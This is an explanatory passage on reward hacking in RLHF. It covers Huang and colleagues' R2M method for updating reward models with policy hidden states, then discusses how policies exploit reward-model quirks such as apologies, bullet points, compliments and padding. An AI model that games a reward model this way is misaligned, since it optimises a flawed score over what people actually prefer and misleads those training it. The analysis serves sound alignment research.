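Huang and colleagues argue that retraining the whole reward model in every round takes too much compute, so their method, R2M, updates only a small part of it. When the policy writes an answer, R2M passes the policy's hidden states to the reward model, where a small added network combines them with the reward model's last hidden state. After each policy update, R2M trains only this network and the scoring head, using the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as the chosen and rejected answers. A second term in the loss widens the score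 differences within each group of answers.

The test of R2M used the Skywork reward model that had scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring head, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

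R2M achieved these gains without new human labels, so it probably could not correct an error like the one about apologies. If an apologetic answer gets the highest score, R2M labels it as the chosen answer, and the loss pushes its score further above the others. The policy's hidden states may help, since Huang and colleagues found that they differ markedly between normal answers and ones that exploit the reward model, but this difference does not show which group people prefer. Their theoretical bound on R2M's error also contains the same term for the shift in answers as the bound for an ordinary reward model.

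Human labels would show whether a feature should raise or lower the score, but only for the features they cover. Suppose the training data don't determine how three features should affect the score, and the reward model happens to add 0.9 points for each apology, 0.6 for each bullet point and 0.4 for each compliment to the user. The policy starts apologising, since apologies add the most points. Annotators reject the apologies, and the retrained model subtracts points for them. The next policy writes bullet points, which the new comparisons may not have tested. If each round removes the exploit that adds the most points, later rounds have less to gain, which fits the diminishing returns that other researchers have seen from repeated retraining.

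Retraining can also create exploits. The reward model scores all answers with the same network, so lowering the score of apologetic answers also changes the scores of text with related features. If the apologetic answers in the new comparisons were mostly short, the reward model might learn to penalize short answers as well as apologies, and the next policy could raise its score by padding. Developers can reduce this risk by pairing answers that differ in little besides the apology. They also need to keep the old comparisons, because a reward model trained only on the latest ones could lose what it learned in earlier rounds and again reward an exploit that annotators had already rejected.
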